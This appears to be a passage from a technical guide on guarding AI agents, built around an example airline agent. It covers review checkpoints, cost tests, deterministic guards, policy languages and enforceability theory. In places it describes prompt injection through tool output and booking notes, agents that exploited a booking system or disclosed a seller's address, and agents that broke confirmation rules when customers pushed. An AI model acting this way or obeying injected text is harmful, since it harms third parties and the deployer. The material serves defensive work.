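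A separate list of risk factors helps a deployer decide whether an action belongs in one of these groups. Reversibility is the easiest factor to misjudge. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers obligations elsewhere, such as a contract or a sale. Once someone else has bought a cancelled passenger's seat, the airline can only pay for another one. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, asks deployers to consider how far they could remedy a harm, according to The Business Times. That question suits the cancellation better than asking whether it is reversible.

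To judge the stakes of an action, IMDA asks how much error the domain tolerates, and contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. It gives no dollar figure for high-stakes actions. It also asks whether the agent can access personal or confidential information, and treats the risk as higher if the agent keeps that data between sessions.

None of the four kinds of checkpoint is specifically for effects on outsiders. These effects are covered under a risk factor, access to external systems, because an agent can leak data to other organisations or overload their services. Recent incidents suggest that they deserve more weight. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the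 waitlist. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. Neither action harmed the agent's user, so a deployer that considered only harm to itself and its user would have allowed both.

Code can detect some unusual behaviour, such as IMDA's example of an agent that selects a delivery route twice as long as the median distance. The airline could likewise hold any refund more than twice the median for its reason code. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, applies the idea to commands that a developer has already approved. If a developer has whitelisted a command that fetches documentation, and the agent later proposes a similar command that also writes to a file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

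Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, used a shorter list when it handed its internal IT tickets to an agent. It scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the lowest tier, 60% of tickets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes.

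The question about realistic review is a good addition, because a checkpoint doesn't help if nobody has time to staff it. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible, and changes to permissions in the highest, although granting access is a change to permissions. Dayos can withdraw access later, but it can't undo what the person has already read. IMDA's account gives no error rates for any tier.

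### Later checks may add oversight but not remove it

Several checks may apply to one call. For a refund, the catalogue may specify a hold, the guard for R2 may pass the amount, and the check for unusual refunds may flag the refund. The airline needs a rule for combining these results.

Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe an open-source system for agents that has such a rule. It sorts every action into one of ten domains, such as financial, communication or code change, and gives each domain one of four levels. At the lowest, the agent proceeds. At the next it proceeds and the system logs the action for review, then comes a level at which a supervisor must approve first, and at the highest the system always blocks. The domain's level is the floor. Further checks then produce a result of their own, and the system takes whichever is stricter:

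final = max(autonomy floor, safety result)

The three verdicts, from least to most strict, are allow, hold and block, and the strictest one that applies to an action decides what happens to it. For the airline, refunds have a floor of hold. A $90 refund that passes R2 has the verdicts hold and allow, so it waits for a person. A $600 refund has hold and block, so the guard stops it. A baggage change has a floor of allow, so it runs unless a check returns hold or block.

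Because the rule takes a maximum, the order of the checks does not affect the verdict, and the airline can start with those that take the least compute. Adding a check can never turn a block into an allow, so a badly written new check cannot cause a missed violation, though it can cause false blocks and unnecessary holds that no other check can cancel.

The rule also prevents a guard from releasing an action whose floor is hold. If the airline wants refunds of $25 or less to run without review, it has to split the catalogue entry and give small refunds a floor of allow. The head of refunds makes that change on a known date, and a customer can't bring it about by arguing mid-conversation. The new entry also needs a running total, as R2 does.

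A person can approve an action that is on hold, but not one that is blocked. In Lupascu and Lupascu's example, a coding agent wants to deploy software to production. Every safety check passes, but production changes always need at least human approval, so a technical lead reviews the test results and approves the deployment. During a code freeze, a fixed rule would block the same deployment, and no supervisor could approve it. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was not enforced by such a rule. The drawback of a fixed block is that in an emergency, someone has to make the change themselves, with their own credentials.

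CodeBuddy gives its users more latitude. Each user or organisation can set a project's default permissions, and may loosen them for low-risk work such as a prototype with no production credentials. A deployer that wants to keep the maximum rule can let the organisation set the minimum restrictions and treat a user's preference as one more check that can only tighten them.

Lupascu and Lupascu ran more than 2,200 software tests on their system. The tests show that the code works as designed, but not that it reduces the harm agents cause. The checks alone only add the violated rule to the model's instructions. Lupascu and Lupascu say this is about 95% effective but do not explain how they got that figure. Because the model could still disobey, they added a component that intercepts tool calls. The maximum rule protects a deployer only if the intercepting code applies it.

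### A cost test for human review

IMDA's criteria identify candidates for a checkpoint but do not settle how many of them a deployer can afford. Ordinary expected-value arithmetic can help. Four quantities matter:

- p is the share of actions that are still wrong after the guards have passed them.
- L is the average loss from one wrong action, including losses to other people.
- d is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches.
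- c is the cost of one review.

Without a review, each action loses the airline p × L on average. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces this to p × L × (1 − d), and the airline pays c. The review is worthwhile when the reduction is greater than its cost:

hold if p × L × d > c

The figures below are invented. A review takes three minutes of an employee who costs $40 an hour, so c is $2.

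| | Cancellations | Baggage changes |
|---|---|---|
| p, errors left after the guards | 4% | 1% |
| L, loss per error | $300 | $20 |
| d, errors the reviewer catches | 70% | 70% |
| Saving per review, p × L × d | $8.40 | $0.14 |
| c, cost per review | $2 | $2 |
| Verdict | Hold | Allow |
| Error rate at which a review pays for itself, c ÷ (L × d) | 0.95% | 14.3% |

The last row shows how much the decisions depend on the estimates. The airline should let baggage changes run even if its estimate of their error rate is off by a factor of ten. For cancellations, a fourfold reduction in errors would nearly reverse the decision to review them. The reviewers could be much worse than assumed, since reviewing cancellations is worthwhile unless d falls below about 17%.

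The review cost c includes more than salary, because customers wait and reviewers sometimes refuse a correct request. Suppose they wrongly refuse 2% of correct cancellations, and each refusal costs $50 in complaints and repeated work. That adds 0.96 × 0.02 × $50, or $0.96, per review. Cancellations still go on hold, but by a smaller margin.

Losses also vary around the average. With p at 4% and d at 70%, a review pays for itself only if the loss exceeds about $71. If the loss is roughly the price of the ticket, the airline could use code to check the fare, hold cancellations of more expensive tickets for review and let the rest run.

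The airline must then check that it has enough staff for the reviews. If customers request 200 cancellations a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 10 hours, which is more than one person's working day, and requests do not arrive evenly. The reviewers cost $400 a day, catch between five and six of the eight wrong cancellations, and save $1,680. Reviewing held refunds takes additional hours.

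If the airline can staff only five hours, it should raise the fare threshold until only 100 cancellations a day need review. Reviewing 200 a day would leave 90 seconds for each, which would halve c but probably lower d as well.

### Where the cost test gives the wrong answer

Comparing average savings with the cost of review can let through an action that has a small chance of causing a ruinous loss. Suppose the airline had not narrowed the baggage tool's account, and one baggage change in a million corrupted the fare table at a cost of $1 million. This would add only $0.70 to the saving from each review, for a total of $0.84, which is less than the $2 a review costs, so the verdict would still be allow. But the airline makes 600 baggage changes a day, or 219,000 a year, so it would have about a one-in-five chance of corrupting the table in any year. Reviewing every change would cost $438,000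 a year and, even if reviewers caught 70% of such errors, would prevent an expected loss of only about $153,000. Removing the account's access to the fare table takes a few hours of work, once. Where L is ruinous, the deployer should reduce L or remove the capability before considering review.

The airline also does not know the true error rate, p, before release, and a test run without errors sets only an upper limit on it. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After 100 correct cancellations in a row, an error rate of 3% is therefore still plausible. For baggage changes, about 20 correct trials in a row bring the upper limit below the break-even point of 14.3%. Cancellations have a break-even point of 0.95%, so the airline needs about 315 in a row without an error.

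Even that holds only if the test customers behave like the real ones. Agents in the *Concordat* experiments broke their confirmation rule only when customers pushed. An attacker who has found a working injection will use it repeatedly, and p for those calls may be close to one.

The reviewers' catch rate depends on how much they have to review. IMDA warns that requiring people to approve continuously can lead to alert fatigue and automation bias, although it gives no rates. Suppose the airline adds all 600 baggage changes to the 200 cancellations, and d falls from 70% to 50% for both. Losses from baggage errors then fall from $120 to $60 a day, but losses from wrong cancellations rise from $720 to $1,200. The airline pays $1,200 a day for the extra reviews and loses $420 a day more to errors. Holding one kind of action can therefore make reviewers miss more errors in the others, which the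 formula leaves out when a deployer applies it to one capability at a time.

### Approving every write

A deployer could skip the estimates and hold every action that changes something for a person's approval, letting only reads run. Code can usually separate writes from reads, and a person sees the harmful actions that nobody thought to write a rule for. Tencent's CodeBuddy comes close to this by default. It reads files freely but asks before it edits a file, runs a command or makes a network request. Singapore's authorities similarly advise consumers to have personal agents ask before sending messages, deleting or sharing files or posting publicly, and to choose one-time approval over "always-allow", as The Straits Times reports in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*.

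This advice suits a person who supervises one agent on their own account, but an organisation with thousands of customers has too many actions to review this way. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", and Tencent lets users relax its defaults because of alert fatigue. If the airline's agent makes 200 cancellations, 600 baggage changes, 100 refunds and 1,100 emails a day, reviewing each for three minutes would take 100 hours a day. Most of that time would go to actions that justify only a few cents of checking, and the rule would still miss harm done by reading data, such as the exposure of personal data.

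Having a person approve every write makes sense during a pilot. If the airline gives the agent to 2% of its customers, the 2,000 daily writes fall to 40, which take two hours to review. The airline also learns the agent's error rates. It would see about four cancellations a day, so a run of 315 would take about eleven weeks.

The airline should not treat the reviewers' rejection rate as the error rate, however, because reviewers miss some errors. If 4% of cancellations are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they reject only 2.8% of cancellations. Even a run with no rejections may contain errors that nobody noticed. Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of approved actions against the customer's original request. Dayos does something similar for its automated tickets, with a designated reviewer auditing a selection every two weeks.

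## Writing a deterministic guard

The verdicts for refunds and cancellations assumed that code had already settled R1 and R2 before a member of staff saw the call. That code is a function:

(verdict, reason) = guard(tool name, arguments, current state)

A deterministic guard reads records, makes no model calls and writes nothing. Reddy and colleagues defined their airline guards this way. Those guards returned only allow or reject, and could read only operational records that the agent could also read. A guard needs almost no compute because it makes no model calls. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into guards, reports decision times in microseconds.

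Because a guard is deterministic, an investigator can replay its decisions from the log. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) replayed their own guard's logs and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. The time of day has to be an input, because a guard that read the system clock directly could reach a different decision when replayed later.

### One call from proposal to log

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a trip, and the model proposes `cancel_reservation` with the reference "k7m2qx", in lower case with a space at the end.

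1. **Intercept.** The program that runs the agent's tools passes the call to the guard before any tool starts.
2. **Put the call into a standard form.** Code checks the arguments against the tool's schema, removes the space and capitalises the reference. It also converts amounts to whole cents and email addresses to lower case.
3. **Read the state.** Code fetches the booking from the database, with a revision number that changes whenever the record does.
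4. **Evaluate the rules.** Reddy and colleagues stop at the first rule that rejects a call. Running every rule takes little longer, and the agent then learns of all the failed rules at once.
5. **Return a verdict with a reason.** Code takes the strictest result, including the catalogue's floor, and attaches the reason.
6. **Execute.** If the verdict is allow, or a person has approved a hold, the program notes that the call is about to run and then runs the tool. Otherwise the model receives the reason in place of a result.
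7. **Log.** The program records the call as proposed and in standard form, the revision it read, the version of each rule, the verdict, the reason and the outcome, which may be "unknown".

Sharma and Shah propose much the same order. They add checks on spending and on sensitive data before the tool runs, and a check on its output afterwards.

### One action in several forms

The airline has five narrow tools, so its second step is short. An agent with a shell, a browser and several software libraries can carry out the same action in many ways. A programmer's agent can publish code with a plain command, with that command plus a harmless setting, or with the command wrapped inside another shell. A rule that looks for the plain command misses the wrapped one, and searching for dangerous words anywhere in the text blocks an agent that is only looking them up in the manual.

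In *CAVA*, Wang (2026) proposes translating every such form into one record before any rule applies. The record gives the tool, the operation, its target, the systems it touches and whether it can be reversed. A hash of selected fields, a short code computed from them, serves as the action's fingerprint. Rules and approvals then refer to the fingerprint, so an approval still holds if the agent rewords the command but lapses if it changes the target. The choice of fields is critical because if the fingerprint left out the amount, an approval for a $50 refund would also cover one for $400.

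CAVA passed every check in a test set of 384 variants, but Wang wrote the set, describes the scores as regression evidence and builds a commercial product on the design. CAVA can only recognise forms that someone has written a translator for, and the safe course is to block any others. In one of their benchmarks, Sankar and colleagues' guard blocked 5,792 calls, almost half of them general shell commands, because it could not determine what they would do.

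### R1 and R2 as code

```
R1(call, records, requested_at):
    booking = records.booking(call.reference)
    if any leg of booking has status FLOWN:
        return block, "a leg has already been flown"
    if booking.refundable:
        return allow, "refundable fare"
    if requested_at - booking.created_at < 24 hours:
        return allow, "booked under 24 hours ago"
    return block, "non-refundable and not under 24 hours old"
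```

The flown-leg test must come first because it overrides the other two, as the "and" in R1 requires. The comparison is strict, so a booking exactly 24 hours old fails. Both times must be in the same time zone.

```
R2(call, records, today):
    customer = records.booking(call.reference).customer
    counted  = sum of today's refunds to customer, including pending ones
    if counted + call.amount > 500.00:
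        return block, "over the $500 daily limit"
    return allow, "within the $500 daily limit"
```

If one customer asks for three refunds of $200 on the same day, R2 gives:

| Request | Counted before | Total with this refund | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $200 | $0 | $200 | Allow |
| Second $200 | $200 | $400 | Allow |
| Third $200 | $400 | $600 | Block |

The first two still go to a member of staff. A third request for $100 would pass R2, since it brings the total to exactly $500. The airline also has to decide which time zone's midnight ends the day. Counting in whole cents avoids rounding errors. In one benchmark, Sankar and colleagues' system stopped 72 calls because it mishandled the precision of prices.

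### Facts the agent cannot supply

Both functions take only the booking reference and the amount from the tool call, and look up the other facts in the airline's records. If the cancellation tool had an argument called "refundable", the model could fill it in with whatever the customer had claimed. In one task in Reddy and colleagues' benchmark, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with guards handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Agents without guards did so in at most one of 16, because the model acted on the customer's false claim.

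Text that arrives through a tool can be just as unreliable. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, points out that a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote. In an example from LeanGuard, a note hidden in a tool's output tells a shop's agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The guard blocks the call because it finds no recorded confirmation from the customer and no such card on the account. The airline's guards should likewise read fields such as the fare type and the purchase time, and ignore the free-text notes on a booking, because anyone who can write in those notes could add "supervisor approved refund".

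A customer's consent is harder to establish. In LeanGuard's design, the surrounding program, not the agent, shows the customer the exact action and records the answer. The confirmation is valid once, for those arguments and that revision of the record. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent wrongly. One recorded approval omitted the customer's limit on the payment.

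### Acting on the state that the guard checked

A guard can read the right record and still allow the wrong action if the record changes before the tool runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent can check a file or web page and then act on an out-of-date copy. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested agents for this flaw on 66 tasks. The survey reports that the paper's countermeasures cut the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. One of them merges the check and the action into a single tool, so the model doesn't run between them.

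Putting the check in a guard shortens the gap but does not close it, and a human checkpoint lengthens it. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket 23 hours after buying it, and the request waits two hours for a reviewer. The booking is then 25 hours old. R1 does not specify which moment counts. The fair reading is the moment of the request, so the pseudocode takes `requested_at` as an input. The flown-leg test needs current records, because a passenger who boards during the wait no longer qualifies. The program therefore runs R1 again after approval, with fresh records and the original request time.

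The record could still change in the last fraction of a second before the cancellation, so the program can make cancelling K7M2QX conditional on the record still being at the revision that the guard read. If it is not, the program goes back to reading the state.

A conditional write cannot cover a refund, because the payment service is outside the airline's database. Instead, the program locks the customer's entries in the refund ledger, runs R2, adds a pending entry for the new amount and releases the lock. The refund goes to a reviewer or the payment service only after these steps. The program makes the pending entry, so the guard still writes nothing. LeanGuard reserves the action in the same way before each tool runs. The catalogue's limit of one refund in progress per customer protects against the same error more crudely.

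The payment service may also time out, leaving the airline unsure whether the money went out. Agenra and LeanGuard both still count such an attempt against the limit. If the second $200 refund times out, R2 still blocks the third, which is a false block if the second never went through. If R2 didn't count the second, the airline could pay $600. Staff can correct a false block by checking the payment service's records.

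### Guards on text

A reply to the customer is also an action, although it involves no tool call. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The attack succeeded in 289 episodes, but LeanGuard had not admitted a call that changed anything in any of them, and in 158 it had admitted no call at all. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a misreported bill or a request for card details under a false pretext. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, exclude attacks on text from their guard's scope, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) names this as one of its main limitations.

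Deployers can prevent some of this harm by running text through a guard before anyone receives it, as Agenra does with responses that need protection. Three kinds of check are simple to write.

The first is a schema. For the refund confirmation, the model supplies only the refund's number, and code fills in a fixed template. The free-text email tool accepts one recipient, a subject and a body, and has no field for copies or attachments.

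Next, code converts the recipient and the address on the booking to a standard form, then compares them. The airline could go further and remove the recipient from the schema, so that the program always takes it from the booking.

A guard can use fixed patterns to find data that an outgoing message must not contain. Code can find card numbers by their length and check digit. Booking references are harder, because a search for six capital letters or digits also finds "REFUND". The guard should look up each match in the database and hold the message only if the reference belongs to another customer. Patterns cannot catch disclosures such as "the passenger in 14C is flying to Lisbon", or a card number spelled out in words. The guard must also check the complete message before the customer sees it, so the airline cannot show a reply word by word as the model produces it.

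### Plain code, AgentSpec and Progent

Reddy and colleagues wrote their guards as small Python functions, much like the pseudocode above. Plain code can look up any record and do any arithmetic, but different programmers may handle errors, reasons and logs differently, and a manager may not be able to read the code.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, is a small language that gives every rule the same three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. In this language, R2 might read:

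```
rule @daily_refund_limit
trigger issue_refund
check exceeds_daily_limit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A manager can follow this, but somebody still has to write `exceeds_daily_limit`, the Python function that contains all of R2. The enforcement options also need care. `user_inspection` asks the agent's user, who at the airline is the customer requesting the refund, so the airline would have to redirect the question to staff. `stop` ends the agent's whole task, even if the customer has other requests. A third option has the model reconsider and propose another action, which the rules must also check. The fourth runs a predefined action. Unlike a check on proposed calls, it lets an AgentSpec rule trigger when the agent finishes, find a refund without a confirmation email, and send the email that R4 requires.

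Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool by name, with conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation:

```
allow  issue_refund   when amount <= 500
allow  email_customer when to == "ana@example.com"
forbid email_customer when body matches <card number>
```

The forbidding rules apply first, and a call that matches no rule does not run. A list like this is easy to read and audit. But the conditions can refer only to the call's arguments and to fixed values, so they cannot express R1. The first line would let all three $200 refunds through. To enforce R1, code outside Progent would have to lower the limit after each payment, from $500 to $300 to $100, and the third request would then fail.

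Shi and colleagues expect the rules to change during a task. A language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, for example by fixing a recipient once it is known. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add any need approval, as 6% did in one benchmark. The solver can compare the rules because they are restricted, but no program can do this for arbitrary Python code. *Extending the Formalism* points out that Progent's guarantees still depend on correct and complete policies.

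Progent also lets an organisation set permanent rules above those for the task. If a permanent rule allows a call, a stricter task rule cannot reverse that decision. This conflicts with taking the strictest verdict, so the airline's permanent rules should only prohibit calls.

LeanGuard takes the most formal approach. It expresses policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proves that the guard's decisions match a formal definition of what its rules mean. The rules can refer to history, such as whether the agent has read a booking before changing it. The proof does not show that the rules match the written policy, so people still had to check that by hand. The benchmark's airline policy took 14 rules and 288 lines.

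For this airline, plain code is the best choice for R1 and R2, with a Progent-style list of permitted tools and arguments as an outer layer.

### Defaults, failures and placement

Whoever writes the guard also has to decide what happens when no rule applies or the guard breaks, and where the guard runs.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny | A forgotten rule causes a false block, which somebody reports | Nothing works until someone has written permits |
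| Default allow | Quick to add to a running agent | A forgotten rule causes a missed violation, which may go unnoticed |
| Fail-closed | A fault cannot let a forbidden action through | A fault can halt the service |
| Fail-open | The service continues during a fault | Anyone who can crash the guard can get past it |
| Guard in the tool | Covers every caller; check and write can share a transaction | Needs access to the tool's code |
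| Guard in front of the tool | One place for all rules and logs; works with tools from suppliers | Other routes to the same system bypass it |

Progent and LeanGuard deny by default. AgentSpec acts only when a rule's conditions hold, so it allows by default. Default deny can block legitimate work when permits are missing. In LeanGuard's DTap evaluation, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read but not to write, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where such tasks rarely needed a write, success did not fall. The airline can deny by default with little difficulty, because it has only five tools to write permits for.

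Reddy and colleagues made their guards fail open so that bugs in them would not cause additional false blocks. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success, but not for a tool that pays out money. A fault can also be less obvious than a crash. If a leg's status is empty, a careless version of R1 would allow the cancellation because the status is not "FLOWN". LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and blocks the call. The airline's guards should do the same for refunds, cancellations, emails and personal data. For baggage changes, which staff can correct, the airline could let calls through during a fault and review them the next day.

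Where the airline owns the tool, as with cancellations, the rule belongs inside the tool, and the guard in front can handle the standard form, the floor and the log. Repeating the rule in both places is risky. When Reddy and colleagues put guards in front of retail tools that already enforced their own rules, a bug made the guards block corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

### What the agent learns from a block

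After a block, the program can return a message that the call did not run, a message that also includes the reason and a hint, or a corrected call. Sankar and colleagues compared the first two on τ²-bench, using five of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted 278 tasks under each condition.

| All five models | Bare denial | Failed rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
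| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denials followed by the identical call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. They completed fewer when the guard denied actions without feedback, and this drop is statistically significant. The drop with feedback was smaller and could be due to chance, as could the difference in task success between the two kinds of denial. Agents recovered more often with feedback, but over 90% of denied actions stayed undone even then. Many of these should have stayed undone, because the policy did not allow them or the agent had already carried them out.

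The largest model did worse with feedback than with bare denials (71.2% versus 75.9%). Feedback is unlikely to have caused the difference, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model completed only with bare denials, the run with feedback never involved a denial.

To correct a denied call, LeanGuard searches for a similar call that keeps the user's intent and proves that the policy permits it. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to the value of an argument, and the search found a permitted alternative for 88 of those, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the alternatives redirected a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the experiments, so no agent received a correction, and the effect of corrections on task success is unknown.

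Correcting a call may also produce a result the customer doesn't want. A program could turn the third $200 refund into one for $100, which R2 permits, but a customer who is owed $200 may prefer to wait for a member of staff. The agent should offer the smaller amount instead of paying it automatically.

The hint should name a step that complies with the policy, such as explaining the fare rule to the customer. Progent's standard message gives the reason for the block and includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments. After a blocked cancellation, an agent that follows this advice might propose a refund for the price of the ticket, which R2 would permit if the ticket cost less than $500. The reason should not reveal anything the customer is not allowed to know, such as the name on somebody else's booking. Some agents will repeat a blocked call regardless of the message. One of Reddy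 and colleagues' tasks failed in all five runs because the agent kept running into the same rejection. After two or three identical blocks, the program should pass the conversation to a person.

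## Telling which rules a deterministic guard can enforce

Code could apply all of R1 and R2 but only the address half of R3, and it could not make the agent send the email that R4 requires. Better programming would not have removed these limits. A guard that decides whether to allow an irreversible action can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite step and the guard has the memory and facts to detect that step. A deployer can check both conditions from the rule's wording before anyone writes code.

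### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes which security rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. According to Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary, such a rule must meet two conditions. The sequence of actions alone must determine whether the system has complied, and once something bad has happened, no later action can make the sequence compliant. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

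The first condition excludes some privacy rules. Schneider's example is a rule about whether information flows from one variable to another, which nobody can determine from a single run. Suppose a caller asks the airline's agent whether J. Smith is on a flight, and the agent replies "I can't discuss that" if Smith is aboard and "no" if not. Neither reply contains a passenger's record, but the caller learns the answer because the agent would have replied differently otherwise. A guard that checks only the actual conversation cannot detect this.

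### Soundness and transparency

*What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to guards on tool calls. A policy P is the set of all sequences of actions that the rules permit. The sequences have no fixed end, because the agent can always act again. A finite sequence is a bad prefix if no continuation of it is in P. For example, three refunds of $200 to one customer on one day form a bad prefix under R2, whatever the agent does next. P is a safety property if every forbidden sequence begins with a bad prefix.

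The guard knows which actions have taken effect so far, receives the next proposal and allows or blocks it. Ray defines two qualities:

- A guard is **sound** if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes.
- A guard is **transparent** if it lets every action through unaltered whenever the proposed sequence is one that P permits.

A sound guard has no missed violations and a transparent guard has no false blocks. Each is trivial to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent. Ray's theorem gives the condition for having both, provided that P permits at least one sequence:

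a deterministic guard can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property AND the guard can recognise every good prefix

A good prefix is a finite sequence that contains no bad prefix. In Ray's model, the guard can store a fixed number of values and keep counters for each key, such as a customer. It can also look up a fixed set of facts, which the theorem assumes are correct.

One direction of the proof is by construction. If the guard can recognise good prefixes, it blocks exactly the proposals that would turn a good prefix into a bad one, so it is sound and transparent.

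For the other direction, suppose P is not a safety property. Then some forbidden sequence x has no bad prefix, so for every t, the first t actions of x also begin some permitted sequence. Now suppose an agent proposes the actions of x one at a time to a transparent, deterministic guard. The guard must allow the first t actions in the permitted sequence. Because it makes the same decision whenever the history and proposal are the same, it also allows them in x. This holds for every t, so all of x takes effect and the guard is not sound.

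The memory condition follows similarly. A sound and transparent guard allows every action of a good prefix and blocks the first action that would make it bad, so the guard recognises the good prefixes. Ray's paper was still under review, but this part builds on established theory and is short enough to check by hand.

### R1 to R4 under the theorem

| Rule | Step at which a violation occurs | What the guard needs | Enforceable |
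|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The cancellation | Booking record, time of the request | Yes |
| R2 | The refund that takes the day's total above $500 | A running total for each customer and day | Yes |
| R3, address | The email | Address on the booking | Yes |
| R3, content | The email | A judgement of whether the text contains another customer's data | Only as well as the judgement |
| R4 | None | Knowledge of what the agent will do later | No |

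The running total for R2 is the kind of memory that the theorem requires. Ray enforces a similar limit with one counter per recipient per day and a trusted clock that supplies the day.

A "yes" in the table holds only if the records are complete and up to date. If the airline takes an hour to mark a leg as flown, the guard for R1 can allow a cancellation that the policy forbids. When a fact is missing, a guard can't be both sound and transparent. For example, counting a refund that timed out towards the $500 keeps the guard for R2 sound but not transparent.

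A deterministic guard cannot enforce R4, for the reason given in the proof, and Ray uses almost the same rule as an example. An agent that issues a refund without an email has not yet broken R4, because the email could still come, even a year later. A guard that allows the refund cannot make the agent send the email, and a guard that blocks it also stops refunds that the agent would have confirmed.

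### Rewriting R4

The airline can replace R4 with a rule that a guard can enforce. The most reliable way is to remove the separate refund tool and give the agent one tool, `refund_and_confirm`, which pays the refund and sends the fixed template. R4 then becomes "no payment except through the combined tool", and any violation occurs at a specific call. The tool's ordinary code now handles the email, and it should queue the email in the same step that records the payment and retry until the mail server accepts it, because the server may be down when the money goes out.

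The program could instead hold back the refund until the agent has proposed the email, and then release both. Ray notes that an older class of monitors, called edit automata, can enforce pay-then-confirm rules by delaying actions in this way. This works only if the action can wait. The airline's refunds already wait for staff review, so the program could require a draft email before it passes on the request.

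Adding a deadline doesn't let a guard enforce the rule. If the email has to go out within an hour, the rule is broken when the hour runs out. Basin and colleagues separate the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, and a guard can only observe the passing of time. A deadline is still useful for a scheduled program that finds unconfirmed refunds and sends the missing emails.

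### Judgements and their errors

Whether an email contains another customer's data is a fact about a definite step, so R3 is a safety property. But code cannot establish that fact when the email describes a passenger in ordinary words. The airline can use a second language model, known as a judge, to score each email for risk, and block those above a threshold. The judge will cause some harmless emails to be blocked and let through some that break R3.

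Of the airline's 1,100 emails a day, 100 are refund confirmations from the fixed template. Suppose that 5 of the other 1,000 contain another customer's data, and that the judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of permitted emails.

- It stops 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 violations a day and misses one every two days.
- It blocks 0.04 × 995, or about 40, permitted emails a day.
- Its guard precision is 4.5 ÷ 44.3, or about 10%.

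Nine in ten blocked emails are therefore harmless, although the judge is right about 96% of all emails. Violations are so rare that a small error rate on permitted emails leads to more wrongly blocked emails than blocked violations. If the airline holds flagged emails for a person to review instead of blocking them, its staff must review 44 a day.

A lower threshold catches more violations but blocks more permitted emails. Suppose it reduces misses to 2% and raises false flags to 20%. The judge then stops 4.9 violations and blocks 199 permitted emails, which is 0.4 more violations stopped and 159 more permitted emails blocked than at the higher threshold. The change is worthwhile only if a leaked record harms the airline at least about 400 times as much as a blocked email.

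For any given rate of misses, a judge with fixed information about each email cannot reduce its false blocks below a certain rate. Ray derives this limit from a 1933 theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Combining judges that see the same information cannot lower the limit, but giving a judge more information can. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction came from the user in one call and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When also shown the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in almost all pairs, while one with 3 billion did little better than chance. The airline's judge should therefore receive the booking along with the email.

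### Tests of 23 judges

Ray had 23 judges score 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The chance that a judge gave a random attacker's goal a higher score than a random ordinary request ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. No judge did significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google that reached 81%, and larger models were not consistently better. The test had too few items to show that the judges are equally good. The judges also saw only instructions, without a conversation or tool call, so their scores may not carry over to a working agent.

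Ray also set each judge's threshold by a method that guarantees an average miss rate no higher than δ, the limit the deployer chooses. The method ranks the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and blocks every request that scores at least as high as the violation in position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. If that position is below 1, it blocks everything. Ray had only 17 or 18 violations for setting each threshold, so with a 5% limit all 23 judges had to block every request. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

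The airline would need at least 19 known violations to set a threshold for a 5% miss rate. If one email in 200 is a violation, somebody has to read about 3,800 emails to find them. The threshold would equal the lowest of the 19 scores, so a single leak that the judge scored low could make it block most emails. Inventing examples takes less work, but the guarantee holds only if future violations resemble them.

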